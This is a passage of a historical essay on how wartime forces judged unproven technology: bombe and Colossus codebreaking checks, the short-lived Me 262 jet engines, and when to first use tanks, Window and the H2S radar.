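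Carter's menu without loops gave 2,373 stops over the 60 rotor orders, which one person would have needed about 150 to 200 hours to check. Only 16 were free of contradictions, and ten of those broke German rules about the plugboard, such as a ban on connecting adjacent letters of the alphabet. The codebreakers tested stops like the remaining six on a British cipher machine that could imitate an Enigma, looking for fragments of German outside the crib.

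The crib alone could not identify the right key. Carter puts the chance that a wrong key will reproduce a crib of L letters at 1 in 25^L. With the 13-letter crib in his example and about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible keys, roughly a hundred wrong keys would pass. But a wrong key would not turn the many other letters in the message into German. The codebreakers could therefore accept or reject an answer without asking anyone in the field or knowing how the bombe had reached it.

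They could also automate part of the checking. Turing described plans for a device, nicknamed the "machine gun" for its clicking, that would examine each stop for contradictions in about five seconds. A hundred stops would have added only eight minutes to a 25-minute run. By the end of March 1941, Bletchley had a bombe that checked and printed its own stops.

### Faults that the check could miss

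If a fault made the bombe stop in the wrong place, the checkers lost a few minutes. Some faults were even easier to identify. The wiring should have prevented certain contradictions from appearing in a stop, so when one appeared, the staff knew the machine had a fault.

It was much harder to notice when a bombe failed to stop at the right setting, because the result looked just like that of a wrong crib. The staff could check for this fault by running a crib whose key they already knew, but on new messages they usually had no way to tell which had happened.

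The bombe section's records give some idea of how common this was. The section completed 36,002 jobs during the war. Of these, 20,414 were "up", which presumably means they found the key, and 505 were "missed". The report does not define a miss, but its efficiency figure of 97.6% is the number of jobs that were up divided by the number that were either up or missed, so a miss was probably a job that should have succeeded. If so, misses were rare, although the section could count only the ones it discovered.

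The remaining 15,000 jobs, about 42% of the total, found nothing. Many probably had a wrong crib. In others, the middle rotor had moved partway through the phrase, but the bombe was set up as if it had stayed still. For a menu covering 14 positions, the chance of such a move was 14/26, or 54%. The codebreakers dealt with this by running several menus, each based on a different assumption about where the rotor had moved.

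Codebreakers could tolerate a 42% rate of fruitless bombe runs because they could try another crib, whereas the same failure rate would have been terrible for a torpedo. Bletchley had five bombes in June 1941, and Britain had 211 by the end of the war. Bletchley read about 39,000 Enigma messages a month in 1942 and 84,000 a month by the autumn of 1943.

Delay could still do serious harm. German submarines sank 585 merchant ships between the start of the war and December 1940, while Bletchley could not read their Enigma messages. If Bletchley had delayed Victory until it had a machine with fewer limitations, it would have saved little and lost five months of practice.

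### The Lorenz cipher and Heath Robinson

From 1941, the German high command increasingly used a different machine, made by the Lorenz company, to communicate with its army groups. According to Copeland's *Colossus*, it enciphered teleprinter messages by adding a second letter to each letter of the message. Each letter was a pattern of five dots and crosses. Where the two patterns had the same mark, the result was a dot, and where they differed, it was a cross. Adding the same letter again removed it, so the receiver needed only an identical machine with the same settings.

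The letters to be added came from two sets of five wheels. One set moved with every letter of the message, but the other sometimes stood still. Bill Tutte, a young mathematician at Bletchley, had worked out the structure of the machine by January 1942 without seeing it. In November he found a way to use the irregular movement to attack the cipher. When the second set of wheels stood still, changes from one cipher letter to the next depended only on the message and the first set.

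Tutte's method needed only the first two rows of dots and crosses, so it involved only two wheels, one with 41 positions and one with 31. For each of the 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible starting positions, someone had to compare the changes in the message with the changes the wheels would have produced, and count how often they agreed. A wrong position would give about 50% agreement and the right one about 55%.

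With 10,000 letters, a wrong position would score about 5,000, give or take 50, and the right one about 5,500, so the right one would be easy to identify. With 1,000 letters, the right position would score about 550, but about one of the 1,270 wrong ones would probably score as high by chance. The method therefore needed long messages, and a message of 10,000 letters required 12.7 million comparisons. A clerk who made one comparison every second without a break would have needed about five months.

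Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, proposed counting electronically. A prototype began operating in June 1943, and its users called it Heath Robinson, after a cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated contraptions. It compared two loops of punched paper tape, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns.

In the usual account, Heath Robinson was unreliable because its two tapes had to run at high speed and stay exactly in step. They stretched, slipped and tore, and the machine could give different totals when its operators repeated a count. Occasional miscounts did little harm. If the machine got one comparison in a hundred wrong at random, the score for the right setting would fall only from 5,500 to about 5,490. But if one tape slipped by one place, the agreement would disappear for the rest of the run, and the operators could discard the right setting without knowing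 it.

### Flowers's case for valves

Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in London, wanted to generate the wheel patterns with electronic valves instead of reading them from a tape. His machine, Colossus, would still read the message from a tape, but it would take its timing from the tape's holes, so a little stretching would not matter.

This required well over a thousand valves, and many people at Bletchley doubted that such a machine would run for long without a failure. The arithmetic seemed to support them. If a machine has 1,500 valves that each last 3,000 hours on average, one will fail about every two hours. For the machine to run for 40 hours between failures, its valves would have to last 60,000 hours on average.

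Flowers had better evidence about valves than the sceptics did. Most people knew valves from radio sets, which their owners switched on and off every day and often knocked about. Flowers had worked with valves in telephone equipment that stood still and ran continuously, and had found that they rarely failed if left on. Copeland writes that Flowers had designed equipment with more than 3,000 valves. Colossus was new, but its most doubtful component already had a record under similar conditions. That record would have shown little about valves in a proximity fuze, which had to survive being fired from a gun.

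Bletchley remained cautious, and in the usual account it kept relying on machines like Heath Robinson while Flowers built Colossus with the Post Office's support. Colossus was working at the research station in December 1943 and did its first real job at Bletchley in February 1944. In March the authorities ordered four more, and in April raised the order to 12. The second was working by June, when the Allies landed in Normandy. By the end of the war, ten were running day and night.

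Checking a result from Colossus took more skill than checking a bombe stop, because Colossus found the positions of only some of the wheels. Another machine then removed those wheels' contribution from the message, and a codebreaker tried to work out the rest by hand. He might guess that the German word for "urgent" came near the beginning and add its letters to the text. If this gave a sequence such as 888EE00WW, the guess was probably right, because characters repeated when the second set of wheels stood still. If the result from Colossus was wrong, no guess would work, and the codebreaker would have wasted his time.

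### The American bombes

In early 1942, German submarines in the Atlantic began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor. This multiplied the number of rotor positions by 26, and the expected number of false stops for any given menu rose by the same factor. A run of 10.4 minutes would have taken four and a half hours, so Britain and the United States needed much faster bombes.

In the usual account, the US Navy ordered large numbers of bombes from the National Cash Register Company in Dayton, Ohio, before the first prototypes could run reliably. The prototypes' drums turned so fast that their electrical contacts failed. The company solved the problem during 1943, and Copeland writes that the bombes began entering service in Washington in August. About 125 were working by the time Germany surrendered, and Bletchley used them by cable almost as easily as its own.

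The Navy's risk was smaller than it might appear. Britain had 49 bombes operating by the end of 1942, so the method was well proven and the main uncertainty was speed. If the new machines had failed, the Navy would have lost money, engineers' time and months of work on submarine messages, but no ship would have sailed with a defective weapon.

Some attempts at faster or larger bombes failed. *Historical background* describes one British high-speed type, in use from August 1942, as more experimental than operational. In 1944 engineers coupled four ordinary bombes into a machine called Giant, but further developments soon made it obsolete, and they separated it into four ordinary bombes for use.

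### What a correct decrypt left uncertain

A correct key proved that the codebreakers were reading what a German had written, but the writer could be mistaken. On 25 April 1943, Field Marshal von Weichs sent the high command an assessment of Soviet forces around Kursk, where Germany was planning a major attack. Bletchley deciphered the message, which revealed a good deal about German plans, but von Weichs admitted that he could not tell whether the Soviet build-up was for attack or defence. Even with the right key, the translators had to mark several words as uncertain.

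On 30 April, five days after von Weichs sent the message, Britain sent Stalin a report based on it. The delay mattered little because the Germans did not attack until 4 July. But a message giving a submarine's position could be useless after five days, however accurately Bletchley had read it.

The codebreakers also had no quick way to check what other people inferred from a decrypt. A commander has the same problem when an AI model writes an intelligence report that nobody verifies. In July 1942 the Admiralty feared that the German battleship *Tirpitz* was about to attack convoy PQ 17 on its way to the Soviet Union. In the usual account, no decrypt showed that the *Tirpitz* had put to sea to attack, and the intelligence officer responsible believed it had not. The Admiralty ordered the convoy to scatter anyway. German aircraft and submarines then sank about two-thirds of its merchant ships,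 which no longer had an escort.

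## Jet aircraft and engines that wore out in hours

The Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, entered combat in the summer of 1944. It was about 90 miles per hour faster than any Allied fighter in Europe, but its engines wore out after 10 to 25 hours. The Luftwaffe knew this before it fielded the aircraft, whereas the US Navy took 21 months of war to find and fix the faults in its torpedoes. Germany lacked the metals to fix the engines, and by 1945 it was also short of trained pilots, fuel and working railways.

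### What wears out in a turbojet

A turbojet draws in air at the front, and a compressor, made up of spinning bladed discs, squeezes it. Fuel burns continuously in the combustion chambers behind. The hot gas then drives a turbine, another bladed wheel, which turns the compressor through a shaft. The gas leaves at the back faster than the air came in, and this produces a thrust of about

F = m × (v_jet − v),

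where m is the mass of air passing through each second, v_jet the speed of the exhaust and v the speed of the aircraft. An engine that takes in 20 kilograms of air a second and speeds it up by 440 metres per second has a thrust of 8,800 newtons, or about 1,980 pounds. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet* gives that thrust for the final version of the Jumo 004, the engine of the Me 262.

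A turbojet burns fuel continuously, and its turbine blades have to spin in the hot gas. In a piston engine, each burst of flame lasts a fraction of a second, so the metal can cool between bursts. At 8,700 revolutions a minute, a turbine blade 30 centimetres from the shaft accelerates at about 25,000 times the rate of gravity. The valves in a proximity fuze had to survive a similar load for an instant, but a turbine blade has to bear it for hours while red hot.

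Hot metal under load slowly stretches, which engineers call creep. A common estimate of how long a part will last under a given load, the Larson–Miller relation, is

T × (20 + log t) = constant,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and t the life in hours. Suppose a blade lasts 25 hours at 1,000 kelvins (727 °C). If it runs 20 degrees hotter, it will last only 9.5 hours, and if it runs 20 degrees cooler, it will last 68. A small difference in temperature could therefore explain why some engines lasted 10 hours and others 25.

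### Steel in place of nickel

The alloys that best resist creep contain a lot of nickel and chromium. The historian Price writes in *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter* that the Allied blockade had left Germany critically short of both. Junkers built the first Jumo 004s without worrying about scarce metals, then redesigned the engine to use as little of them as possible. It made the flame tubes, which enclosed the burning fuel, from mild steel with a baked-on coat of aluminium to stop them oxidising. The tubes gradually buckled in the heat.

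The first turbine blades contained some nickel, but Junkers later used a steel containing manganese and 12% chromium. Workers folded and welded the blades into a hollow shape so that compressor air could flow through and cool them. This saved metal and made the engine easier to build, but shortened its life.

Junkers ran engines through several 100-hour tests in 1943, with about 50 hours between overhauls, although accounts differ on whether these engines contained the scarce metals. According to Price, the pre-production engines rarely lasted more than ten hours in aircraft. The National Archives' *The German Jet Me-262 in 1944* (2014) gives only four or five hours for the engines in the first experimental Me 262. The engines' nominal life was still under 20 hours in the spring of 1944 and reached 25 that June.

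Hush-Kit's *10 myths you shouldn’t believe about the Messerschmitt 262* (2022), an aviation blog article, argues that engines needed an overhaul after ten hours only in the worst case, and that their total life was 25 to 30 hours. This is compatible with Price's figures. The article also claims that ceramic blades raised the life to 100 hours or more in early 1945, which is harder to believe because Price found that the engine was still not fully reliable that spring.

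One fault came from vibration rather than from the metal. In the second half of 1943 turbine blades began to break, and Junkers looked for flaws in the material and rough surfaces. In December the Air Ministry brought in Max Bentele, a vibration specialist. Each blade passed six combustion chambers on every turn, so at 9,000 revolutions a minute it received 900 pushes a second. Bentele found that one of the blade's natural frequencies lay within the engine's running range, so the pushes made the blade resonate. Junkers made the blades a millimetre shorter and more tapered, which raised their natural frequency, and lowered the engine's top speed to 8,700 revolutions a minute.

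Pilots also had to be gentle with the throttle. If a pilot opened it quickly, extra fuel reached the flame before the compressor could supply enough air, and the engine might overheat, catch fire or go out. The engine was also slow to gain speed, so a pilot who had throttled back to land was usually committed to landing. If he tried to go around, he risked hitting the ground before the thrust returned.

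The Luftwaffe could at least plan for creep. Mechanics could measure how far a blade had stretched and change the engine when the blade reached its limit. A force that knows its engines last 25 hours can order enough spares, if its suppliers can make and deliver them.

### From the first jet flight to combat

On 25 March 1942 the test pilot Fritz Wendel took off in an Me 262 with two BMW jet engines under its wings and a piston engine in its nose. Both jets failed soon after take-off, and he got home on the piston engine. On 18 July he flew for 12 minutes on jet power alone, using two Jumo 004 engines.

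The Luftwaffe was in no hurry to get jets because its main battles were in North Africa and the Soviet Union, where it needed rugged aircraft that could use rough airfields. By October 1942 it had ordered only 30 jets. American daylight raids on Germany in 1943 led it to order large-scale production, with a target of 60 aircraft a month by the end of May 1944. Deliveries came to only 28 in June because the engine's design was still changing. That month the authorities decided that an engine life of 25 hours was good enough in the circumstances and froze the design for mass production.

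The first combat unit, nine fighter-bombers, moved to France on 20 July 1944. To keep the secret engines out of Allied hands, the Luftwaffe forbade its pilots to fly below 13,000 feet over enemy territory. They could hit very little from that height. Meanwhile, a test unit in Bavaria was practising interceptions on lone Allied aircraft. The unit, soon known as Kommando Nowotny after its commander, Walter Nowotny, shot down five in August, although it rarely had more than four jets fit to fly.

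At the end of September the unit had 23 jets and moved to north-west Germany, where there were many Allied fighters. On 7 October it sent up five jets, its largest effort so far. An American pilot, Urban Drew, was circling overhead in a Mustang, a piston-engined fighter that was much slower than an Me 262 in level flight. He waited for two jets to leave the runway, dived on them and shot both down before they could pick up speed.

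The Allies soon began flying standing patrols over the jets' airfields. The patrols needed no new equipment, and the Germans could do little about them because jets had to fly slowly during takeoff and landing.

In its first full month, Kommando Nowotny claimed 19 Allied aircraft. It lost six jets in combat, while accidents and technical failures destroyed seven more and damaged nine. The jets landed at around 100 knots, and their tyres, made of synthetic and reclaimed rubber, tended to burst on heavy landings. On 8 November, Nowotny died in a fight with Mustangs while the fighter commander Adolf Galland was visiting to find out what had gone wrong. Galland withdrew the unit for training and modifications.

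The Luftwaffe took about five weeks to recognise that it had sent the jets into combat too early and with too few aircraft. The American torpedo bureau was far slower, but these problems were much easier to recognise than to solve.

### More than a thousand delivered, 58 flown

By 10 January 1945 the factories had delivered more than 500 Me 262s, but only about 60 were with operational units, and none of these was a day fighter. Three day-fighter groups of 30 aircraft each were still preparing, because winter weather delayed their pilots' training and every large American raid stopped it. The groups began large-scale attacks on American bombers only in March.

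| Date | Jet sorties | Allied aircraft shot down | Jets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 February 1945 | Several | 0 | 6 |
| 18 March 1945 | 37 | 8 | 2 |
| 31 March 1945 | 58 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 April 1945 | 55 | 17 | 27 |

Me 262 fighters flew their most sorties in a day on 31 March, when they flew 58 and shot down less than 1% of the Allied aircraft over Germany. On a more typical day a unit might fly half a dozen. By the end of April the Luftwaffe had accepted more than 1,200 Me 262s, but it never had more than about 180 with front-line units. Its pilots claimed 542 victories in the jet. The true number is probably lower, since on 18 March they claimed 13 and American records suggest they shot down eight.

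Most of the jets lost on 10 April were short of fuel and had slowed down to land. Pilots' inexperience made such losses more likely. Walther Hagenah, who converted to the Me 262 early in 1945, told Price that his ground school lasted one afternoon. The instructors warned him to handle the throttles carefully but would not let him look at the engines, because they were secret. Some pilots in his unit had only about a hundred hours' flying time, and he thought it "almost a crime" to send them into action.

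The Luftwaffe also gave jets to former bomber pilots, who could fly on instruments in bad weather but had hardly any training in air combat. They flew the disastrous mission of 9 February. On 25 February their unit lost another twelve jets, four of them to an attack on its airfield, and had to go back to training.

Short-lived engines made it hard to train pilots properly. Ten hours of practice would have used up two engines at their 1943 lifespan, or four-fifths of an engine at their 1945 lifespan. Jets ran on a synthetic fuel made from coal, so they did not need the aviation petrol whose shortage grounded much of the piston-engined fighter force. But Hagenah remembered occasional shortages of jet fuel and spare engines. He believed that the factories were making enough but that the transport system was too chaotic to deliver it.

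### Whether Hitler wasted a decisive weapon

On 23 May 1944 Hitler learned that none of the Me 262s built so far could carry bombs. He was furious and ordered the Luftwaffe to bring the aircraft into service first as a fast bomber. After the war Galland and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, complained that Hitler had held back the one fighter that could have stopped the Allied bombers. Both had reasons to prefer an explanation that blamed him.

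Price estimates that Hitler's order delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks. When he gave it, the engine was not ready for mass production and no Me 262 unit was ready for combat in any role. By the time he withdrew it in September, more than a hundred fighter airframes stood idle for lack of engines. In the National Archives' account, the fighter pilot Johannes Steinhoff recalled that a ban on discussing the Me 262 had made the hopeless state of Germany's daytime defences even worse. Such a ban may well have hindered planning, but lifting it would not have fixed the engine shortage.

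Hitler's idea of using about fifty jets to attack the Allied troops as they came ashore in France wasn't absurd. Price thinks this might have caused the landing at Omaha Beach to fail, but the jets' later record makes that doubtful. On 14 February 1945, jet fighter-bombers flew 55 sorties against British troops near Cleve and dropped about 27 tonnes of bombs, yet the attacks are barely mentioned in British army records.

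The results of 18 March give a rough idea of how many fighters Germany would have needed. That day, 37 jets shot down eight of 1,221 American bombers, or about 0.22 bombers per sortie. A common rule of thumb is that an air force finds it hard to go on once it is losing about 5% of its bombers on each raid, which for this force would have been 61. At the same rate, shooting down that many would have taken about 280 sorties, nearly five times the most the jets ever flew. If the Luftwaffe had sent up all 91 of the Me 262s delivered in September 1944, including the fighter-bombers, it could have expected to destroy about 20 bombers, or 1.6% of a force that size.

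Flying 280 hour-long sorties every day would also have worn out engines quickly:

280 × 2 engines ÷ 25 hours ≈ 22 engines a day, or about 670 a month.

If each engine lasted ten hours, keeping the Me 262 fleet flying would have taken about 1,700 replacement engines a month. Junkers was making around 1,500 a month at the end of the war. About a third of German jet engines never entered service because of poor quality, and new Me 262 airframes, built at 36 a week, took about 310 engines a month. That left roughly 700 as replacements, just enough on paper if each engine lasted about 25 hours. This estimate doesn't account for engines that went into another jet, the Arado Ar 234 bomber, or were lost in crashes.

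Price calls the engine's short life the most important limit on the Me 262. He is clearly right about 1944, but by the spring of 1945 engine production could have supported far more than 58 sorties a day, so the lack of pilots, deliveries and safe airfields probably mattered more. Hush-Kit reports that very few Me 262s lasted beyond 25 to 30 hours, mostly because of pilot error. If so, most of the aircraft would have been lost before a longer-lasting engine wore out.

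The case that Germany missed an opportunity is stronger for the early years of the war. In February 1940 Göring cut the jet engine programme to 35 engineers. With more people, Junkers might have discovered the vibration in its turbine blades a year or two earlier. But more engineers could not have supplied the missing nickel. Price thinks Germany started building Me 262s too early rather than too late, because the airframes came off the assembly lines before their engines were ready.

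### Cheap engines for short lives

Germany built more than 6,500 jet engines, according to Key.Aero's *Wartime German jet engines were made on a vast scale*. Britain built 745 and the United States 296, according to IMechE's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, a review of a thesis by the historian Hermione Giffard. In Shells and Pebbles' *Might and Right* (2024), Giffard describes the German jet engine as a cheaper but inferior substitute for the piston engine, and she does not read the production numbers as a sign of a large technical lead.

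Germany had reason to want a substitute because several of the conventional aircraft meant to replace its older types had failed or run late in 1941 and 1942. Russell, in a review of Giffard's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, reports her figures of 700 hours of work to build a Jumo 004 and 3,000 to build a piston engine, or 1,250 for some BMW types by the end of the war. A Jumo 004 that lasted 25 hours took 28 hours of work for each hour it ran. A piston engine would match that if it ran for 107 hours after taking 3,000 to build, or for 45 hours after taking 1,250. The jet engine therefore took much less work to build, but not necessarily less for each hour of flight, especially as the Me 262 needed two of them.

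If an aircraft will probably crash or be shot down within 25 hours, any engine life beyond that is wasted, so a cheap engine is the sensible choice. The same reasoning led Germany towards aircraft that were cheap in every respect.

The Heinkel He 162 was a small jet fighter with wooden wings, intended for mass production and for pilots with very little training. In the usual account, Heinkel went from the official requirement to a first flight in about three months in the autumn of 1944. Bombing had destroyed the factory that made the best glue for aircraft plywood, and the substitute contained acid that attacked the wood. An undercarriage door came off during the first flight because its glue had failed. Heinkel flew the prototype again a few days later in front of officials, and part of the wing broke away, killing the pilot. The company strengthened the wing and continued development,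 but the aircraft had barely entered service when Germany surrendered.

The first flight had been a clear warning that did little harm, and a few days of tests on glued samples might have saved the pilot. But in a programme meant to produce fighters within months, any pause to investigate would have seemed a serious delay.

The Messerschmitt Me 163 was a rocket fighter that could climb faster than any other aircraft of the war. It burned two liquids that ignited when they touched, used them up within about eight minutes, and then had to glide back and land on a skid. A rough landing could set off whatever fuel was left. A failure often meant losing the pilot, a far greater loss than the one shell the US Navy wasted when a proximity fuze was a dud. Germany took delivery of nearly 300 Me 163s, but by most accounts they shot down fewer than twenty Allied aircraft, and accidents destroyed far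 more of them than the enemy did.

### The jets that stayed at home

Britain's first jet fighter, the Gloster Meteor, also became operational in July 1944. The University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development* notes that the RAF used it against V-1 flying bombs. A V-1 could not shoot back or chase a Meteor as it came in to land, and the fighting took place over or near England, so a pilot in trouble could land at a friendly airfield. By most accounts, the RAF at first barred Meteors from flying over enemy territory so that the Germans could not examine a wreck. It sent some to Belgium in early 1945 and later relaxed the ban, but Meteors never fought the Me 262.

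The United States sent only four of its P-80 jets to Europe before the end of the war, two to Britain and two to Italy, and none fought. But the P-80 was dangerous even outside combat. In October 1944, a crash in California killed Milo Burcham, chief test pilot for the manufacturer, Lockheed. Another crash killed the pilot of one of the two jets in Britain.

The early Meteor's Welland engine could run for 150 hours between overhauls, six times as long as the Jumo 004. Frank Whittle, the British jet pioneer, thought that British and German engines differed most in the quality of their heat-resistant materials. Britain could get nickel for these materials, and it also spent much longer building each engine. According to Russell, Giffard found that British and American manufacturers were thinking less about the war than about the jets they expected to sell afterward.

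The RAF was cautious mainly about where it used the Meteor, which it put into action in the same month as the Luftwaffe first deployed the Me 262. It could be careful because its piston-engined fighters were already winning. The Luftwaffe had also tried to keep its jets from being captured, with the 13,000-foot limit, but had to lift the restriction by the end of 1944 as its position got worse. Air superiority therefore explains more of the difference between the two air forces than temperament does.

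A losing side can have good reasons to gamble. Suppose its proven fighters reliably shoot down 2% of the bombers on each raid, and it needs to shoot down 5% to stop them. A new fighter has a one in ten chance of shooting down 6%, and will otherwise shoot down 1%. Its average is 1.5%, below the old fighter's 2%, but the old fighter is certain to fail. The losing side should choose the new fighter, while a side that needs only 2% should keep the old one.

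The weakness in this argument is that the one-in-ten chance of success depends on the means available. A country under heavy bombing has less fuel for training, worse materials and fewer safe airfields, so a gamble becomes less likely to succeed as the country has more reason to take it. In 1945 Germany could still build hundreds of jets, but it could no longer give their pilots an undisturbed month to learn to fly them.

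The US Navy was also losing when it gambled on the proximity fuze in January 1942. But enemy aircraft could not reach its factories or proving grounds, so its engineers had time to improve the fuze before any ship relied on it.

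## What first use shows the enemy

On 15 September 1916, at Flers–Courcelette in northern France, the British army attacked with tanks for the first time. It had 49 available and got 18 into action. Several of the tank's creators had begged the army to wait until it had many more. Any force with a new weapon may face this choice between using the first few immediately and holding them back until it has enough for a large surprise attack.

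First use can reveal the tactics that go with a new device, or the device itself if the enemy captures one. Sometimes it only shows that such a device is possible, but that may be enough to revive research the enemy had abandoned. However, while a force waits to use the device, people die whom it might have saved, and the secret may leak anyway.

### When to give up a secret

Axelrod's *The rational timing of surprise* (1979) treats new weapons, cracked codes and double agents as versions of one problem, because using one risks revealing it. In his basic model, the best policy is to keep the secret until the stakes pass a threshold.

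A simplified version shows what sets the threshold. Suppose one opportunity arises each month, its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the secret works only once. The chance that it survives another month undiscovered is q. If V is the value of keeping the secret, then

V = q × (1 + V²) / 2, so V = (1 − √(1 − q²)) / q.

The term (1 + V²) / 2 is the average value of next month's choice between using the secret and keeping it. The force should wait for an opportunity worth more than 0.63 if the secret has a 90% chance of surviving each month, or more than 0.27 if the chance is only 50%.

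Unlike the weapons in this model, real weapons usually keep some of their value after the enemy has seen them, and their users improve with practice. A government may also want a rival to know what weapons it has. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in peacetime are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the rival can counter it. In the wartime cases below, how quickly the enemy found a countermeasure also mattered a great deal.

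### Tanks at Flers–Courcelette

Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, had wanted many more tanks for the opening of the Somme offensive on 1 July 1916, according to *The Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 1916*. They were not ready, and the infantry attacked without them, with terrible losses. By September the first few dozen had arrived. Ernest Swinton, an officer who had helped create the tank, warned against using it in small numbers with half-trained crews. The French government sent two envoys to London to try to have Haig overruled, according to Military Wiki's *Battle of Flers–Courcelette*. France was building its own tanks and also stood to lose the advantage of surprise.

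Some of Haig's staff wanted to wait for a mass attack, according to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*, but he ordered the army to use whatever tanks were ready. His offensive had not broken the German line in two and a half months, and autumn rain would soon make the ground worse. In the usual account, he also thought the German army was close to collapse, which would have made September an unusually good time to attack.

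Spartacus Educational's *Tank Attacks* reports that there were 59 tanks in France, 49 of them in good working order. Seventeen of those broke down on the way to the start, and 18 of the 32 that arrived went into action. At that rate, an army with 300 working tanks would have got about 110 into action, so waiting for more tanks would not have solved the reliability problem.

The tanks also harmed their own side. The artillery left gaps in its barrage for them to drive through, and where none arrived, the infantry had to attack without tanks or a full barrage. *15 September 1916*, a tank-by-tank account of part of the battle, describes one tank that fired by mistake on a London battalion crowded in a British trench, killing several men. But a few tanks got more than a mile into the German positions. According to HISTORY.com's *Tanks introduced into warfare at the Somme* (2010), they were too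 slow to hold the ground, but Haig saw their promise and asked for hundreds more.

By most accounts, the German command was less impressed. It ordered a tank, the A7V, but gave it low priority, built only about twenty, and did not send any into battle until March 1918. German troops dug wider trenches and fired at tanks with armour-piercing bullets they already had for use against snipers' shields. In April 1917 they captured two tanks at Bullecourt and confirmed that these bullets could go through the armour. The British put thicker armour on their next model.

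On 20 November 1917 the British attacked at Cambrai with more than 370 fighting tanks and without a long bombardment first. The Germans had known about tanks for 14 months, but the attack still surprised them, and the British advanced up to five miles in a day. A German counterattack soon retook most of the ground. Cambrai suggests that Haig's decision to use tanks in 1916 did not sacrifice much surprise, since the Germans still didn't know when and where the tanks would come. It can't show how far several hundred tanks would have got in the spring of 1917 against troops who had never seen one.

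Waiting would have saved the men who died because of the barrage gaps, and it would have delayed the bullets and trenches the Germans designed to stop tanks. But it would also have postponed Haig's large order, and the army would have discovered the barrage problem during its one big surprise attack. The breakdowns are a weaker argument for early use. Seventeen tanks failed before they reached the start, and the army could have learned as much by test-driving them in England.

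### Window over Hamburg

Window was the British name for bundles of metallised paper strips that bombers dropped to fill radar screens with false echoes. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is about half a wavelength long. The German Würzburg radar, which directed guns and night fighters, worked at about 560 megahertz, or a wavelength of 54 centimetres, so any radar engineer could work out that the strips had to be about 27 centimetres long. The Germans called the strips Düppel, and by October 1942 British intelligence was certain that the Germans fully understood the principle. In the usual account, Hermann Göring had stopped German trials in case the British heard of them.

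The British Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942. They withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would affect the radar sets in night fighters, and so might help German bombers over Britain. By then people throughout the RAF were gossiping about Window, and soon afterwards a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror* alluded to it. That autumn Henry Tizard, the air defence scientist, argued that the secret was out and the RAF should use Window at once. A conference in November postponed its use again.

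In April 1943 another conference found that the strips in production were the wrong size and too few, and that a machine for dropping them was 18 months away. The RAF had been holding Window back for a year without getting it ready. The Chiefs of Staff then decided to wait until after the invasion of Sicily. Churchill approved its use on 15 July, and on the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg, each with orders to drop one bundle a minute.

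| Raids in 1943, unless stated | Bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window (various dates) | 6.1% |
| Ruhr campaign, before Window | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.0% |
| Three raids on Berlin, 23 August to 3 September | 7.2% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July to mid-November | 4.1% |

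Only 12 bombers failed to return on the first night. The Air Staff calculated that Window had saved 78 aircraft, but at the old loss rate of 6.1% the RAF would have lost 48, so the saving was closer to 36.

The Germans took three nights to start adapting. On 27 July their controllers stopped trying to guide each fighter to a bomber and instead broadcast a running commentary on the position and height of the whole bomber stream, so that pilots could find the stream and search for bombers by eye. The Luftwaffe also expanded Wild Boar, in which freelance fighters attacked bombers over the target. Weapons and Warfare describes Wild Boar as very successful as a last resort once Window had blinded the radar. During the three Berlin raids, night fighters probably shot down at least 80 of the 123 bombers lost. By most accounts, the Germans had modified some Würzburg radar sets by November to tell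 moving bombers from drifting paper.

Berlin was further away and more heavily defended than Hamburg, so Window's declining benefit explains only part of the rise in losses between those raids. Even so, Window's full effect lasted little more than a week. A smaller benefit probably continued through the autumn, when losses were slightly below those over the Ruhr even though the bombers often flew deeper into Germany.

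Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that Window might have saved 230 British bombers between April and mid-July 1943. The Chiefs of Staff put the figure at 286. With seven men in each heavy bomber, that would mean about 1,600 to 2,000 airmen killed or captured. These estimates are probably too high, because the Air Staff's case for Window assumed that radar-controlled fighters and guns would be useless against it. If Window had reduced the loss rate over the Ruhr only from 4.7% to 4.1%, the rate in the later raids, it would have saved about 115 of the 872 bombers lost there.

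The gain from waiting was small by comparison. Portal thought that the Germans would have saved 16 bombers over the same three and a half months if they too had used Window. In June 1943 the Air Ministry thought the Germans could steadily send only 10 to 15 long-range bombers at a time against England, and they achieved little when they did use Window. Because of the wait, Window's best nights coincided with very large raids, which devastated Hamburg and killed tens of thousands of civilians. But as a way to protect Britain, the delay is very hard to defend after October 1942, because q was close to zero by then.

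### The bombing radar that crashed near Rotterdam

H2S was an airborne radar that showed bomber crews a rough map of the ground below. It used waves about 9 centimetres long, generated by a cavity magnetron, a powerful valve built around a block of copper. British officials worried about flying it over Germany because the copper block would probably survive a crash. According to the Science Museum's *Dipole Unit associated with the H2S Mk.IIC installation unit*, the RAF first used H2S on 30 January 1943. A Stirling bomber carrying a set crashed south of Rotterdam within four days.

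The Germans had closed their centimetre-wave laboratories in November 1942, and their air ministry had declared the decision irrevocable less than three weeks before the crash. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the minutes of a committee of experts that first met on 22 February to study the wreckage. The committee decided to copy the set and to build receivers that could detect its signals.

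The German engineers already knew the principle. Bernard Lovell, who led the work on H2S, met one of them after the war and recalls in *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron* that the man said the wreck had not particularly surprised him. The engineer's report of February 1943 noted that the magnetron was a copy of a Russian patent. He also told Lovell that Hitler had ordered engineers to disregard it and carry on with the equipment they were already using. The crash therefore mainly revealed that the British had made the magnetron work in an aircraft, and on what wavelength.

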